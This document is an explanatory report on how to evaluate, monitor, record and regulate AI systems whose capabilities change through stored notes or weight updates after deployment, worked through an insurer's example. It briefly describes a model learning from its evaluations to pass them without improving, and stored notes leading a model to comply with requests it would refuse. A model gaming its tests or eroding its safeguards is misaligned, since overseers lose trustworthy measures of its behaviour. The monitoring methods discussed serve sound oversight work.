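*Memory as Belief* (2026) compares two ways of valuing a single memory: removing it from the full set the model would otherwise receive, and giving it to the model alone. The paper favours removal, because testing a memory alone can't show how it works with others. But removing one memory at a time can miss the value of duplicated information. Suppose two notes both record that one firm counts ten work units to the hour, and seven correct answers depend on that fact. The model loses those answers only when both notes are removed. An organisation should therefore remove notes on the same subject together.

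Shortening the prompt can also change the result, whatever text is removed. *VibeMemBench* found that some stored records made agents worse and that many of these records contained stray instructions. Deleting the lines with the instructions added 0.60 successes per case of four attempts, while deleting the same number of other lines at random added 0.48. The harm seems to have come mainly from the length of the records, which the researchers would have missed without the random deletions.

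A *placebo*, such as the notes on burst pipes in the earlier trial, avoids this problem by keeping the length about the same. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), researchers copied agents partway through long tasks and let the copies continue with their saved notes intact, blank or swapped for notes of the same length from another task. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and swapped notes by 11.5, so most of the benefit depended on having notes about the right task. In *VibeMemBench*, useful records raised scores, but the three models given a passage of everyday sentences scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory, though differences of that size could be chance.

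Irrelevant text can still affect a model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a memory about houseplants before asking them questions that required citing news outlets. On average, the memory made no detectable difference to any of five measures, but one model cited right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often. That could be a chance result, since the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting the p-values. The average result is also limited evidence that the memory had no effect, because a confidence interval that includes zero does not rule one out, as *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) points out.

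A placebo can even do harm. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), researchers replaced part of an agent's summary of its situation with invented, irrelevant information of the same format and length. The agent looked things up 18 per cent more than when it had no summary, with an increase in all 20 runs. The insurer should therefore test an empty store as well, because it would overestimate the value of its real notes if it compared them only with a harmful placebo.

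The same idea works on single sentences. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* describes hiding the text that supports an answer and, as a control, hiding an equally long piece of text nearby. The insurer's staff could hide the sentence "ten WU make an hour" and then, separately, another sentence of the same length in the same note. If the labour cost goes from £150 back to £1,500 only when the first sentence is hidden, the answer depends on that sentence.

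These tests work best on questions that the notes could help with. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested individual memories on several kinds of task. A memory helped in 36.0 per cent of the cases where it contained the answer, compared with 6.8 per cent of matched control cases and 9.4 per cent of random ones. It had exactly zero effect in 84.8 per cent of all 1,157 cases. A note that bears on only five of the insurer's 200 questions can't raise the score by more than 2.5 points, so staff who look only at the total could easily miss its effect. Even a relevant memory often goes unused. The model still failed in 54 per cent of the cases where it was given the answer.

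An organisation would benefit from logging which notes the system fetches for each question. Jarmak describes an agent that worked for 41 turns on a task meant to measure the value of a tool and never used the tool. Similarly, if the insurer's system fetches no notes for a question, any difference between runs must have a cause other than the store.

Jarmak also recommends testing the system with the raw records it used to make its notes, as well as with the notes and with neither. If the original accident reports help as much as the notes do, the gain comes from access to the reports. If the notes help more, some of the gain comes from how the system summarised and compared the reports.

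### New questions and a system that has stopped learning

A system that keeps learning during a test can make all of these comparisons less clear. In the condition with an empty store, for example, it might write a note after each question and have 199 notes by question 200. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend suspending learning whenever evaluators measure a system's current abilities. Staff can do this by making the store read-only and freezing the weights. If the product does not allow that, they can restore a saved copy of both before each question.

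During the experiment, the system stops updating its accumulated notes and current weights, but both stay available where the experiment calls for them. Test-time training that restores the weights after each question can stay on if it was on during the acceptance test.

Removing ten questions deals only with the leaks that the staff found. New questions give a stronger check, provided they are about as hard as the old ones. Suppose the staff write 100 questions about accidents that are not in the store. With its current weights and an empty store, the system answers 62 correctly, the same rate as its 124 out of 200 on the old questions. With the accumulated store, it answers 70 correctly.

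The store therefore adds 8 points on the new questions and 11 on the old ones. The difference of 3 points is what six leaked answers out of 200 would produce, but the new test is too small to settle the matter. If 14 answers improved and six got worse, McNemar's statistic is only 3.2. The staff can work out in advance how many questions they need. If p is the share of answers that change and δ is the net gain, a test at the usual 5 per cent level has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain when

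N = 2.8² × p / δ².

With p at 0.20 and δ at 0.08, N is 245. The formula follows from the analysis by Kübler and colleagues, who also note that questions whose answers never change add work to a comparison without making it more sensitive. They found a way to cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose answers did change.

### Better predictions and usable learning

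The supplier may offer other evidence that the weights have learned something, such as a chart showing that the model now predicts the text of the insurer's reports more accurately. Researchers often express this accuracy as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In the earlier "remove and refit" example, the first gradient step lowered perplexity from 2 to about 1.4.

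In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction means that a model can use what it has read. They gave three Qwen3 models invented facts, each linking a made-up name to an access code, and took one gradient step on a low-rank adapter for each fact. They then removed the text and asked for the codes with 48 direct questions, 48 reworded questions and 48 questions after a delay. The loss on the correct answers fell by 0.46 to 0.71 on average, but none of the models produced a correct code.

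The two results are compatible because the probability that a model gives an answer can rise and still be low. In one case, the loss on the correct code fell from 5.29 to 4.70, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. The model always output the most probable token, so it kept answering "1234567890".

Increasing the number of steps from one to sixteen enabled the smallest model to recall the codes in 35 of 48 cases when asked directly and in 26 of 48 when the question was reworded. But the model gave acceptable answers to only 14 of 144 unrelated questions, down from 141 after one step. Testing only recall of the codes would have shown a large gain but not this damage.

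A model can also get better at predicting a text by learning its general style. When Song and colleagues trained the smallest model on one passage at a time and restored its weights after each one, the loss on the next part of the passage fell by only 0.06. When they let the changes accumulate over a series of passages, it fell by 0.38. The larger drop is a real improvement in predicting such text, but it does not show that the model learned any particular fact from a single reading. The insurer's model may learn the phrasing of repair reports and still get the number of work units in an hour wrong.

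Song and colleagues sort claims about learning during use into three levels. The lowest is adaptation to a stream of text or a type of task, and lower loss is good evidence of it. The middle level is information that a model has compressed or stored internally. The highest is learning that changes later behaviour once the original text is gone. They place In-Place Test-Time Training at the lowest level and the method of Acikgoz and colleagues at the middle one. One author did the sorting. A low level reflects what the researchers tested, so a method placed there might still pass a harder test.

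For claims at the highest level, they describe three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum acceptable | Direct and reworded questions without the original text, a stated scoring rule, and a comparison with no update or with the text in the prompt | The system learned under the conditions of the test |
| Strong | Also a delay, unrelated questions, conflicting information where relevant, several models or repeated runs, and matched memory baselines | The learning is robust for the amount of updating tested |
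| Deployment-grade | Also realistic data from many sessions, tests of deletion and of separation between users where data is personal, full costs, and stronger memory systems for comparison | The learning works in a deployed system |

A *matched memory baseline* gives another system the same information and questions, but keeps the information outside the weights. It might put the fact in the prompt, save it in a searchable store or, when a fact changes, replace the old entry with the new one. Researchers must score both systems the same way and should report how much computing, time and context length each method uses. Without this comparison, a supplier could present a resource-intensive change to the weights as an advance when a short note would have worked better.

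In the experiment with access codes, a simple keyword search found the right note for the smallest model every time, and the model answered all 48 questions correctly. But when Song and colleagues reworded the notes and added similar ones about backup codes, the search ranked a wrong note first for all 48 questions, although the right one was among the top three for 47. They tested only one model family and a basic method of changing weights. Their results therefore show that lower loss is weak evidence of usable learning, but not whether a better method would succeed.

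The insurer can apply the same standard to its own system. It has compared the system's answers with and without the store's contents, and the store helped. A larger set of new questions could show whether it also helps beyond the reports it has kept. The only evidence that the weights improved is four extra correct answers, which may be due to chance. To claim more, the staff would have to empty the store, ask about facts from old reports in new words, and check that the current weights give more correct answers than the original ones without doing worse on unrelated work.

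## How should a changing system be monitored and recorded between full evaluations?

The insurer discovered its system's gain only because staff repeated the acceptance test after six months. Until then, they were relying on a score that described an earlier state of the system. Barez describes the general problem in a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Evaluators test a model M and write a report on it, but if the model learns during use, its users get M′, then M″, and so on. The report becomes less accurate as the model changes.

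He describes such an evaluation as having a half-life, which suggests steady decay. But a real system may hardly change for a month and then gain a body of knowledge within a minute of someone uploading a document, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. A fixed expiry date is therefore useful mainly as a backstop. Between full evaluations, an organisation also needs signs of change that are easy to check, and a record that lets it trace and undo the change.

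### Proposals for keeping an evaluation valid

Barez suggests several responses and says that none is fully developed. One is a *drift bound*, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and would trigger a new evaluation if it went further. Choosing the distance is difficult. In Wu's experiments with seven languages, the size of the internal change predicted ability poorly, and a distance between weights would ignore the store. The difference in test scores is closer to what the insurer cares about, and the staff should measure it from the last full evaluation. If they compared each week only with the week before, a system that gained half a point a week would never exceed a two-point limit, even though it would gain 13 points in 26 weeks.

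Another proposal is to log what a model learns from deployment. The log can list the entries added to a store. When the weights change, it can list the training text, date and settings, but these details don't show what the model learned. Song and colleagues' models, for example, could not recall access codes they had been trained on.

Barez also suggests separating the stable parts of a system, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. An adapter on top of fixed weights already partly separates the two. However, each answer depends on both, so an adapter or a stored note could still lead the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For now, separation makes a change easier to reverse but does not prevent it.

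Barez's most ambitious idea is to check a model's internal mechanisms. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could examine those features after every batch of updates. This might use fewer resources than sending thousands of prompts, and it might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. Barez accepts that researchers have no mature methods for following such features while a model learns. The approach also seems better at detecting the loss of a known safeguard than the arrival of a new ability, because nobody could list the new ability's features in advance.

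### A running total of weekly answers

Repeated testing is more practical today, and statisticians have a well-established method for it, the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which dates from 1954. It adds up small pieces of evidence until together they justify an alarm.

Suppose the staff ask the system 40 fresh questions every week, with learning suspended. They expect it to answer 60 per cent correctly, and they want to notice if the rate rises to 70 per cent. Each answer changes a running total S by the logarithm of how much more probable that answer is at 70 per cent than at 60:

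- a right answer adds ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154;
- a wrong answer adds ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.288.

If the total would fall below zero, the staff set it to zero. In a week with 30 right answers and ten wrong ones, the total rises by 30 × 0.154 − 10 × 0.288, or about 1.75. Starting from zero, it reaches 1.75, 3.50 and then 5.24 over three such weeks in a row, so it passes an alarm level of 4 in the third week. In an ordinary week with 24 right answers, it falls by about 0.90 or stays near zero.

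*Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, explains that the total must not go below zero because a good past record would then delay detection of a change. Ordinary weeks would delay detection of a rise in the same way. After 20 of them, a total with no lower limit would stand at about −18, and at 30 right answers a week it would take 13 weeks to reach the alarm level. To detect falls as well, the staff can keep a second total that works in the opposite direction, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes for surgical results.

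### How high to set the alarm

An unchanged system will sometimes perform well by chance for several weeks, so any alarm level will eventually produce a false alarm. Before choosing a level, the staff should decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, gives the same advice. It compared three alarm levels over 48 runs and recommended none of them as a default. It also advises users to calibrate the monitor on stable data from their own deployment.

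A simple guarantee appears in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. With an alarm level of ln γ, an unchanged system will answer at least γ questions on average before a false alarm. For a level of 4, that guarantees only e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55 questions, which is less than a week and a half. The true average is much longer. A common approximation for a level h is

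(e<sup>h</sup> − h − 1) / d,

where d is the average fall per question when nothing has changed, here 0.0226. With h at 4, this gives about 2,200 questions, or 55 weeks, and the true figure is somewhat higher. The table applies the same approximation to other levels.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Alarm at 28 right a week (70%) | Alarm at 30 right a week (75%) |
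|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 years | 61% | Week 5 | Week 3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 28% | Week 6 | Week 3 |
| 6 | 8 years | 11% | Week 7 | Week 4 |
| 6.8 | 19 years | 5% | Week 8 | Week 4 |

If investigating an alarm takes two days, the insurer might reasonably accept one false alarm a year and choose a level of 4. An organisation that suspends its system at every alarm would want a higher level. *KAISEN* warns against simply aiming for no false alarms, because a monitor with a very high alarm level may leave a changed model in use for a long time.

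Simulation is more precise than the approximation. The staff can simulate thousands of years of answers at 60 per cent and count the false alarms. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) does this for hospitals, and its example limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent in one year. The staff usually can't hit their target exactly because the total moves in jumps, as *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out.

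An error in the expected rate can matter more than the choice of formula. The insurer's figure of 60 per cent comes from 200 questions, so it has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the system's true rate was 63 per cent, a level of 4 would produce a false alarm roughly every four months. The staff would benefit from asking several hundred questions at the start, before the system has learned much.

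An alarm rule that works for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports what happened when researchers developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule detected only six of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. If the insurer's supplier replaces the model, the staff should recalibrate the monitor.

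### Hard questions, narrow gains and changed graders

Fresh questions differ in difficulty, so an easy month can look like a gain. *Debate* describes a remedy from surgery, where some patients are much more likely to die than others. Let p be the expected chance of a right answer to a particular question, and R the factor by which the odds rise in the change the staff want to catch. The scores are then

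ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) for a right answer and ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) for a wrong one.

A rise from 60 to 70 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.56. With p at 0.6, the formula gives the same scores as before. A right answer adds 0.34 on a hard question with p at 0.2, but only 0.04 on an easy one with p at 0.9. The staff could estimate p by giving the same questions to a saved copy of the original system or to another fixed model.

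An overall score can also hide a gain on one topic. Suppose the questions cover five topics equally, and the system improves from 60 to 75 per cent on contradictory witness statements alone. Its overall rate rises only to 63 per cent, but the running total tends to climb only if the rate is above about 65. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild fall in quality on one of them, although separate monitors did. Even with separate monitors, if the insurer asked eight questions a week on each topic and accepted a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm in a year, it would need about 20 weeks to detect this gain. It could ask more questions on the topics that worry it most.

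The expected success rate for an unwanted ability may be very low, in which case each right answer counts for much more. If the staff expect 5 per cent and want to notice 15 per cent, a right answer adds 1.10 to the total and a wrong one subtracts 0.11. With ten questions a week, three right answers in each of two weeks are enough to take the total past a level of 4.

Many organisations run an ordinary significance test whenever a new result arrives. Each test can raise a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with every test. When Li applied this practice to data in which nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of cases.

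Li's own method uses betting. With the insurer's numbers, a gambler starts with £1, and the balance is multiplied by 7/6 after each right answer and by 3/4 after each wrong one. If the true rate is still 60 per cent, the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so an alarm set at £20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever sounding falsely, however often someone checks the balance. This fixed bet would respond slowly to a change that came after many months at the old rate, because the balance would by then be tiny.

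The method can also distinguish a change in the system from a change in the grader. Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have marked, and has the current grading model mark some of them again at regular intervals. The answers and the human marks never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the difference between its marks and the human marks. If the alarm for the grader goes off before the alarm for the system, or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the grader.

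When Li replaced one grading model with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When the grading instructions became stricter, it attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. A method closely related to the cumulative sum detected the new grading model in only 8 per cent of runs. The new model moved scores by only 3 to 7 points out of 100, so a method that works well for large changes may miss small ones. Li tested for falls in a product's quality, so the insurer would have to reverse the direction of the test to detect gains.

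### Simulating months of use

A weekly monitor can detect a gain only after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to anticipate how a system might develop. They describe its capabilities and propensities in a *behavioural profile* and call the profile's path over time a *trajectory*.

They propose a *sandbox*, a controlled environment in which many copies of a system go through long simulated use. The insurer's supplier could, for example, give 50 copies six months' worth of invented accident reports in a few days. The reports and questions could come from a script or from simulated users who respond to the system's answers, or the system could choose what to look at next. Simulated users make the trial more realistic, since an analyst who gets good answers about repair costs will probably ask more about those costs. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning and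 tests each copy.

The results could then train a *predictive monitor*, which would forecast a system's future profile from its current state and the material it is about to process. For example, it might forecast an 80 per cent chance that the system will answer more than 70 per cent of questions about witness statements correctly by March. The insurer could intervene before the gain appeared.

Two features of learning systems could defeat this plan. Small differences may grow, as they do in weather forecasting. If d<sub>0</sub> is the difference between two copies at the start, the difference after time t may be roughly

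d<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>,

where λ is called a *Lyapunov exponent*. Suppose the difference doubles every week. Two copies whose test scores differ by a hundredth of a point would then differ by about ten points after ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

A system may also have several stable end states, known as *attractors*. If its first note about a repair firm has the right number of work units, later answers and notes will tend to agree with it. If the first note is wrong, the system may settle just as firmly on the wrong number. Even if all 50 copies in the sandbox settle on the right number, the chance that another copy settles on a wrong one could still be nearly 6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup>). That limit holds only if the simulated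 use resembles real use. An attacker who chose the inputs could make the wrong state much more likely.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both problems plausible for AI systems but leave it to experiments to determine how severe they are. Most of their programme was still a proposal in May 2026. Their one example of a working predictive monitor is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues, which forecasts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window. The forecasts do not cover the effects of stored notes or changed weights.

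They also suggest designs that would make forecasting easier. A *contractive* update rule makes copies of a system more alike when they receive the same material. RPMem's memory would behave this way if its gate stayed at a fixed value below 1, because each identical session would shrink any initial difference between copies. A developer could also stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or have software pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

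### What the record should contain

A monitor can show the insurer that something changed in May, but to identify the change, staff need to know the state of every part of the system before and after it. Qiu recommends that organisations record the sources and permissions of stored material, keep versions of both memories and model weights, and test behaviour after updates.

The insurer could give each state of its system an identifier made from the *hashes* of its parts. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes whenever any part of the file changes.

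| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file the software loads, including adapters; for a hosted model, its exact name, the date and saved replies to fixed prompts |
| Instructions | The full text and its hash; for a supplier's hidden instructions, the product version and date |
| Tools | Names, versions, settings and permissions |
| Store as a whole | A hash, the number of entries and who can use it |
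| Each entry in the store | Its source, date and author (a person or the system), permission to use it, and any entries it draws on |
| Each test | The system's identifier, the questions, the answers, the harness and the grader |

When a store changes hundreds of times a day, the software can log every addition, edit and deletion in order and save a full copy each night. The staff can then rebuild the store as it was at any moment by taking the previous night's copy and repeating the logged changes up to that moment, without needing a named version for every change.

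Qiu also wants separate, auditable ways to roll back the store and the weights. If a harmful answer comes from a note, the insurer can then roll back the store without losing what the weights have learned. The same lesson may be in both the store and the weights, so the record should list which reports went into each note and each weight update.

Restoring an old copy of the whole store can discard many good entries. Suppose the system saved a wrong note on 3 March, and the store has gained 2,000 entries since. Restoring the copy from 2 March removes all 2,000. If each entry lists the entries it draws on, the staff may find that only 14 depend on the wrong note, and correct those instead.

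There is little evidence yet on how well such repairs work. Chen and colleagues found few studies on repairing entries derived from a bad one. A repair has to close every path by which the bad information could return, while a single successful path is enough to prove that an attack works. If the misleading report is still in a shared folder, the insurer's system may read it again and write the same note, so the staff should repeat the relevant questions a few weeks after the repair, once the system has resumed learning.

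### Checking changes before they take effect

An organisation can also require each change to pass tests before adopting it. In April 2026, Qin, Luan and colleagues tried this in *Governed Capability Evolution* on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. A new version of a skill first had to pass checks of its interface, permissions, behaviour and ability to recover from failure. It then ran in a sandbox, then in *shadow mode*, where it received the same live inputs as the active version but did not control the arm. If it passed, it took over under continued monitoring, and the software could restore the old version.

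For each of the three skills, Qin and colleagues prepared six good new versions and eight with deliberate faults. The checks before activation caught six of the eight faulty versions of each skill, or 18 of 24 in total, and let all the good ones through. One missed fault raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just below the limit of 0.05. The researchers report that later stages caught the remaining faults. In a further experiment, shadow mode caught 40 per cent of the problems detected, all of which the sandbox had missed.

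When the researchers disturbed the arm after activation, for example by adding noise to its sensors, about 80 per cent of attempts to restore the old version succeeded. The arm performed only slightly worse with the checks. In the final round, it completed 67.4 per cent of its tasks with checks and 72.9 per cent when every new version took over at once, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for a system like the insurer's. The researchers built the faults themselves, so a detection rate of 75 per cent is weak evidence of how well the checks would catch unexpected faults. Every change was also declared as a new version, whereas the insurer's problem is undeclared change. The reported error rates are also inconsistent. In another part of the study, the checks caught every faulty version, but the false-accept rate was 54 to 64 per cent, which the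 researchers interpret partly as good versions being rejected.

The insurer could still borrow the idea by declaring changes that would otherwise be silent. New notes would go into a waiting area, and a second copy of the system would use them in shadow mode for a week before they joined the main store. This would slow the system's learning. If the 40 analysts together receive two reports with work units every working day, a correction that waits a week comes too late for about ten of those reports. The insurer might admit simple facts at once and hold back notes that change a procedure, such as the one about skipping a second approval.

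### When to run a new evaluation

Barez calls for clear triggers for re-evaluation but gives no numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to set its own. Laws and contracts may add other triggers. The values below are examples for the insurer.

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of data | The store has doubled since the last full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| Kind of data | Someone wants to add medical files for the first time | Test related abilities before the system can search them |
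| Change in score | A running total passes its alarm level | Rule out faults in the test, then run a full evaluation |
| New access | A new tool, permission, connection or group of users | Test with the new access before switching it on |
| Time | Six months without a full evaluation | Full evaluation |

It is sensible to evaluate the system each time the store doubles because further material of the same kind tends to add less and less. If the store starts with 500 entries and gains 150 a week, it doubles after about three weeks, and again at about 10, 23 and 50 weeks. The insurer would run four evaluations in the first year, three of them in the first six months. For a system that changes its weights, the staff could measure the amount of training text instead.

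A trigger based only on the volume of new data would miss a single important document, so there should be another based on the kind of data. Software can compare the statistics of new documents with those of old ones, but this is unreliable for small batches. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the population stability index, one of the measures tested, raised a false alarm on nearly all of 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 samples. More simply, the insurer could label each document by type and require a test when a new type appears.

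New access is worth testing in advance because it takes effect immediately. When the IT department gave the insurer's system a spreadsheet program in April, the system could total long tables the same day, but a monitor would have needed several weeks to detect the change.

After a full evaluation, the staff should reset the monitor. If they accept the new score of 73 per cent, they make it the expected rate and choose a new rise to watch for. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn. But a baseline that automatically follows the latest scores would hide a gradual gain, so only a full evaluation should change it.

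### Cost, privacy and tests that teach the test

Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that nobody can test a general-purpose system after every change if it adapts often and separately to each user. A weekly monitor is less expensive because it tests much less. Forty questions a week come to 2,080 a year, about as many as in ten runs of the insurer's acceptance test. The computing is cheap, but writing and checking the questions takes ten hours a week if a person needs 15 minutes for each one.

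Closed claims could save much of that time. Investigators have already established the cause of each accident, so the staff can use the original report as the question and the finding as the answer, provided they keep the file out of the store until after the test. Li's monitor saves money by using a cheap model to grade every answer and an expensive one to grade a sample. Its main configuration cost 64 per cent as much as having the expensive model grade everything, and a less sensitive configuration cost 21 per cent as much.

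Chan also mentions *metamorphic testing*, which does not require knowing the correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If the insurer's staff swap the names of the two drivers throughout a report, the system should also swap them in its conclusion about fault. This works on any new report, but it measures only consistency, and a system's answers can be consistent and still wrong. Chan says researchers had not yet applied such methods to continual learning and that the methods would probably not be sufficient.

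If each of the 40 analysts has a private store, the insurer effectively has 40 systems. Asking each system 40 questions a week would take 1,600 questions. Asking each one a single question keeps the total at 40 and tracks the average, but it would miss an unusual gain in one analyst's system.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem, because accident reports contain names, injuries and addresses. The change log can refer to a document by its hash without copying its text, but the nightly copies of the store contain everything. If a claimant asks the insurer to erase their data and the staff delete it from the live store, restoring a copy from before the deletion brings the data back. Qiu asks for both rollback and forgetting, and an organisation can combine them by keeping a list of deletions and applying it after every restoration. It can then no longer reproduce some old states exactly,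 and should note this beside the old test results. The staff should also limit who can read the logs and how long they keep them.

Frequent testing may itself change the system. Barez and Chan both warn that if a model learns from its evaluations, it may learn to pass them without becoming better or safer. Suspending learning during each test reduces this risk, but the insurer should also check that the supplier does not use the test questions for training. Using new questions each week helps because the system can't reuse earlier answers, though it could still learn to recognise the style of a test.

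Staff also gradually fit a system to its weekly test if they keep whichever settings score best, even when the system's learning is off. They could guard against this by reserving some questions for full evaluations and never using them to choose settings.

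## What do laws and developers' safety frameworks require when capability changes without a release?

The insurer can choose its own triggers for a new evaluation, but laws and suppliers' policies may add others. Most of these rules apply when someone releases a product, gives it a new purpose or changes its risks. A capability gain that comes only from accumulated data doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, so in most cases it probably wouldn't oblige anyone to test the system, report the change or seek approval.

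### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants. In insurance, the high-risk uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a system that only reads accident reports probably does not qualify. If it does not, the high-risk rules do not require anyone to retest the insurer's system after its 13-point gain.

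A supplier of recruitment software, which the Act calls a *provider*, has more duties. A provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and its customers are *deployers*. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment "in the event of a substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same customer. The July 2026 amendments did not change this paragraph of Article 43.

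CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, explains that a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unexpected gain in capability is therefore not enough by itself. A system can become more capable and still meet all the requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

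The Act also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that point.

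Suppose a supplier declares that its recruitment system will learn from recruiters' decisions every month. It expects accuracy to stay between 80 and 88 per cent, with a difference of no more than three points between male and female applicants. Six months later, there are several possible outcomes:

- With accuracy at 86 per cent and a difference of two points, the exception applies and the supplier needs no new assessment.
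- With accuracy at 86 per cent and a difference of seven points, the system has left its declared limits in a way that probably affects compliance, so the supplier probably needs a new assessment.
- With accuracy at 91 per cent and a difference of two points, the system has also left its limits, but only by improving.

The last case is the hardest. CERRE warns that changes beyond the limits set in the risk assessment could create new risks, so the supplier could not safely ignore the result. But if the supplier checked and found that the system still met every requirement in the same way, the definition would not seem to require a new assessment. Under the Act, a gain in capability counts only if it affects the system's compliance or purpose.

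Whether stored notes count as learning is less certain. The exception refers to changes in the system, not just the model, and the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A system that handles work units correctly because it saved a note in March seems to fit that description. CERRE also proposes that official guidance list changes that may affect compliance, such as new data sources, tools, revised instructions and fine-tuning. These are only proposals, and CERRE's work on the subject received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

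A provider has some control over the outcome because it writes the initial plan. If the recruitment supplier had declared an accuracy range of 60 to 99 per cent, almost any gain would have fallen within it. CERRE notes that providers face a strategic choice about how broadly to define the assessment. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, though some biometric systems need an outside assessment. A new assessment would therefore create work and a record, but usually not a request for approval.

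### Improvements that affect other systems

A gain within the declared limits can still cause trouble elsewhere. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's system estimates patients' risk before surgery. Other vendors' systems use this estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and decide how sensitive the ward alarms should be. The first vendor retrains its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, under a plan declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people.

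Suppose the system rated a patient as high-risk before the update and now correctly rates her as medium-risk. The ward system responds by loosening its alarm threshold. Its designers validated that threshold with the old ratings, so the alarm may now sound too late, even though nobody has altered the ward system. The risk from the combined systems has changed, but perhaps none of the vendors has made a substantial modification.

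The insurer could have the same problem if another program uses its system's answers, for example to decide which claims need a human investigator. The staff could not tell from a better score on the 200 questions whether that program still works well.

### Postponed dates and continued monitoring

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For systems that are products or safety components under certain other EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

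The duties will apply to systems already in use on those dates only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A recruitment system sold in 2026 might therefore remain exempt for years while its store keeps growing, if regulators decide that new notes do not change its design. They could also decide that notes that alter its behaviour count as a design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

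Once the duties apply, providers must also monitor their high-risk systems after sale and collect data on how they perform. This duty doesn't depend on a new version, so it is probably the part of the Act most likely to reveal an unrecorded gain. Providers must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. The guidance and template may clarify whether providers should look for unexpected abilities as well as failures.

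### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language model inside the insurer's product. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with these rules. Developers that sign it agree to write a report on each model's risks and to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting those risks.

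The Code's examples of reasons to update the report include changes in how people use the model and material changes in capability through further training, new tools or more computing per answer. All of these can happen without a new version number. Developers also generally have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. If a developer discovered that customers' stored notes were giving its model a dangerous ability, it would probably have to revise its report, but it would have to discover this first. An improvement in the model's ability to read accident reports would hardly affect the developer's case that the model is safe.

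Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a customer that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing. For a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Adding data to a store involves no training, so it would never count towards this threshold, however much it improved the system.

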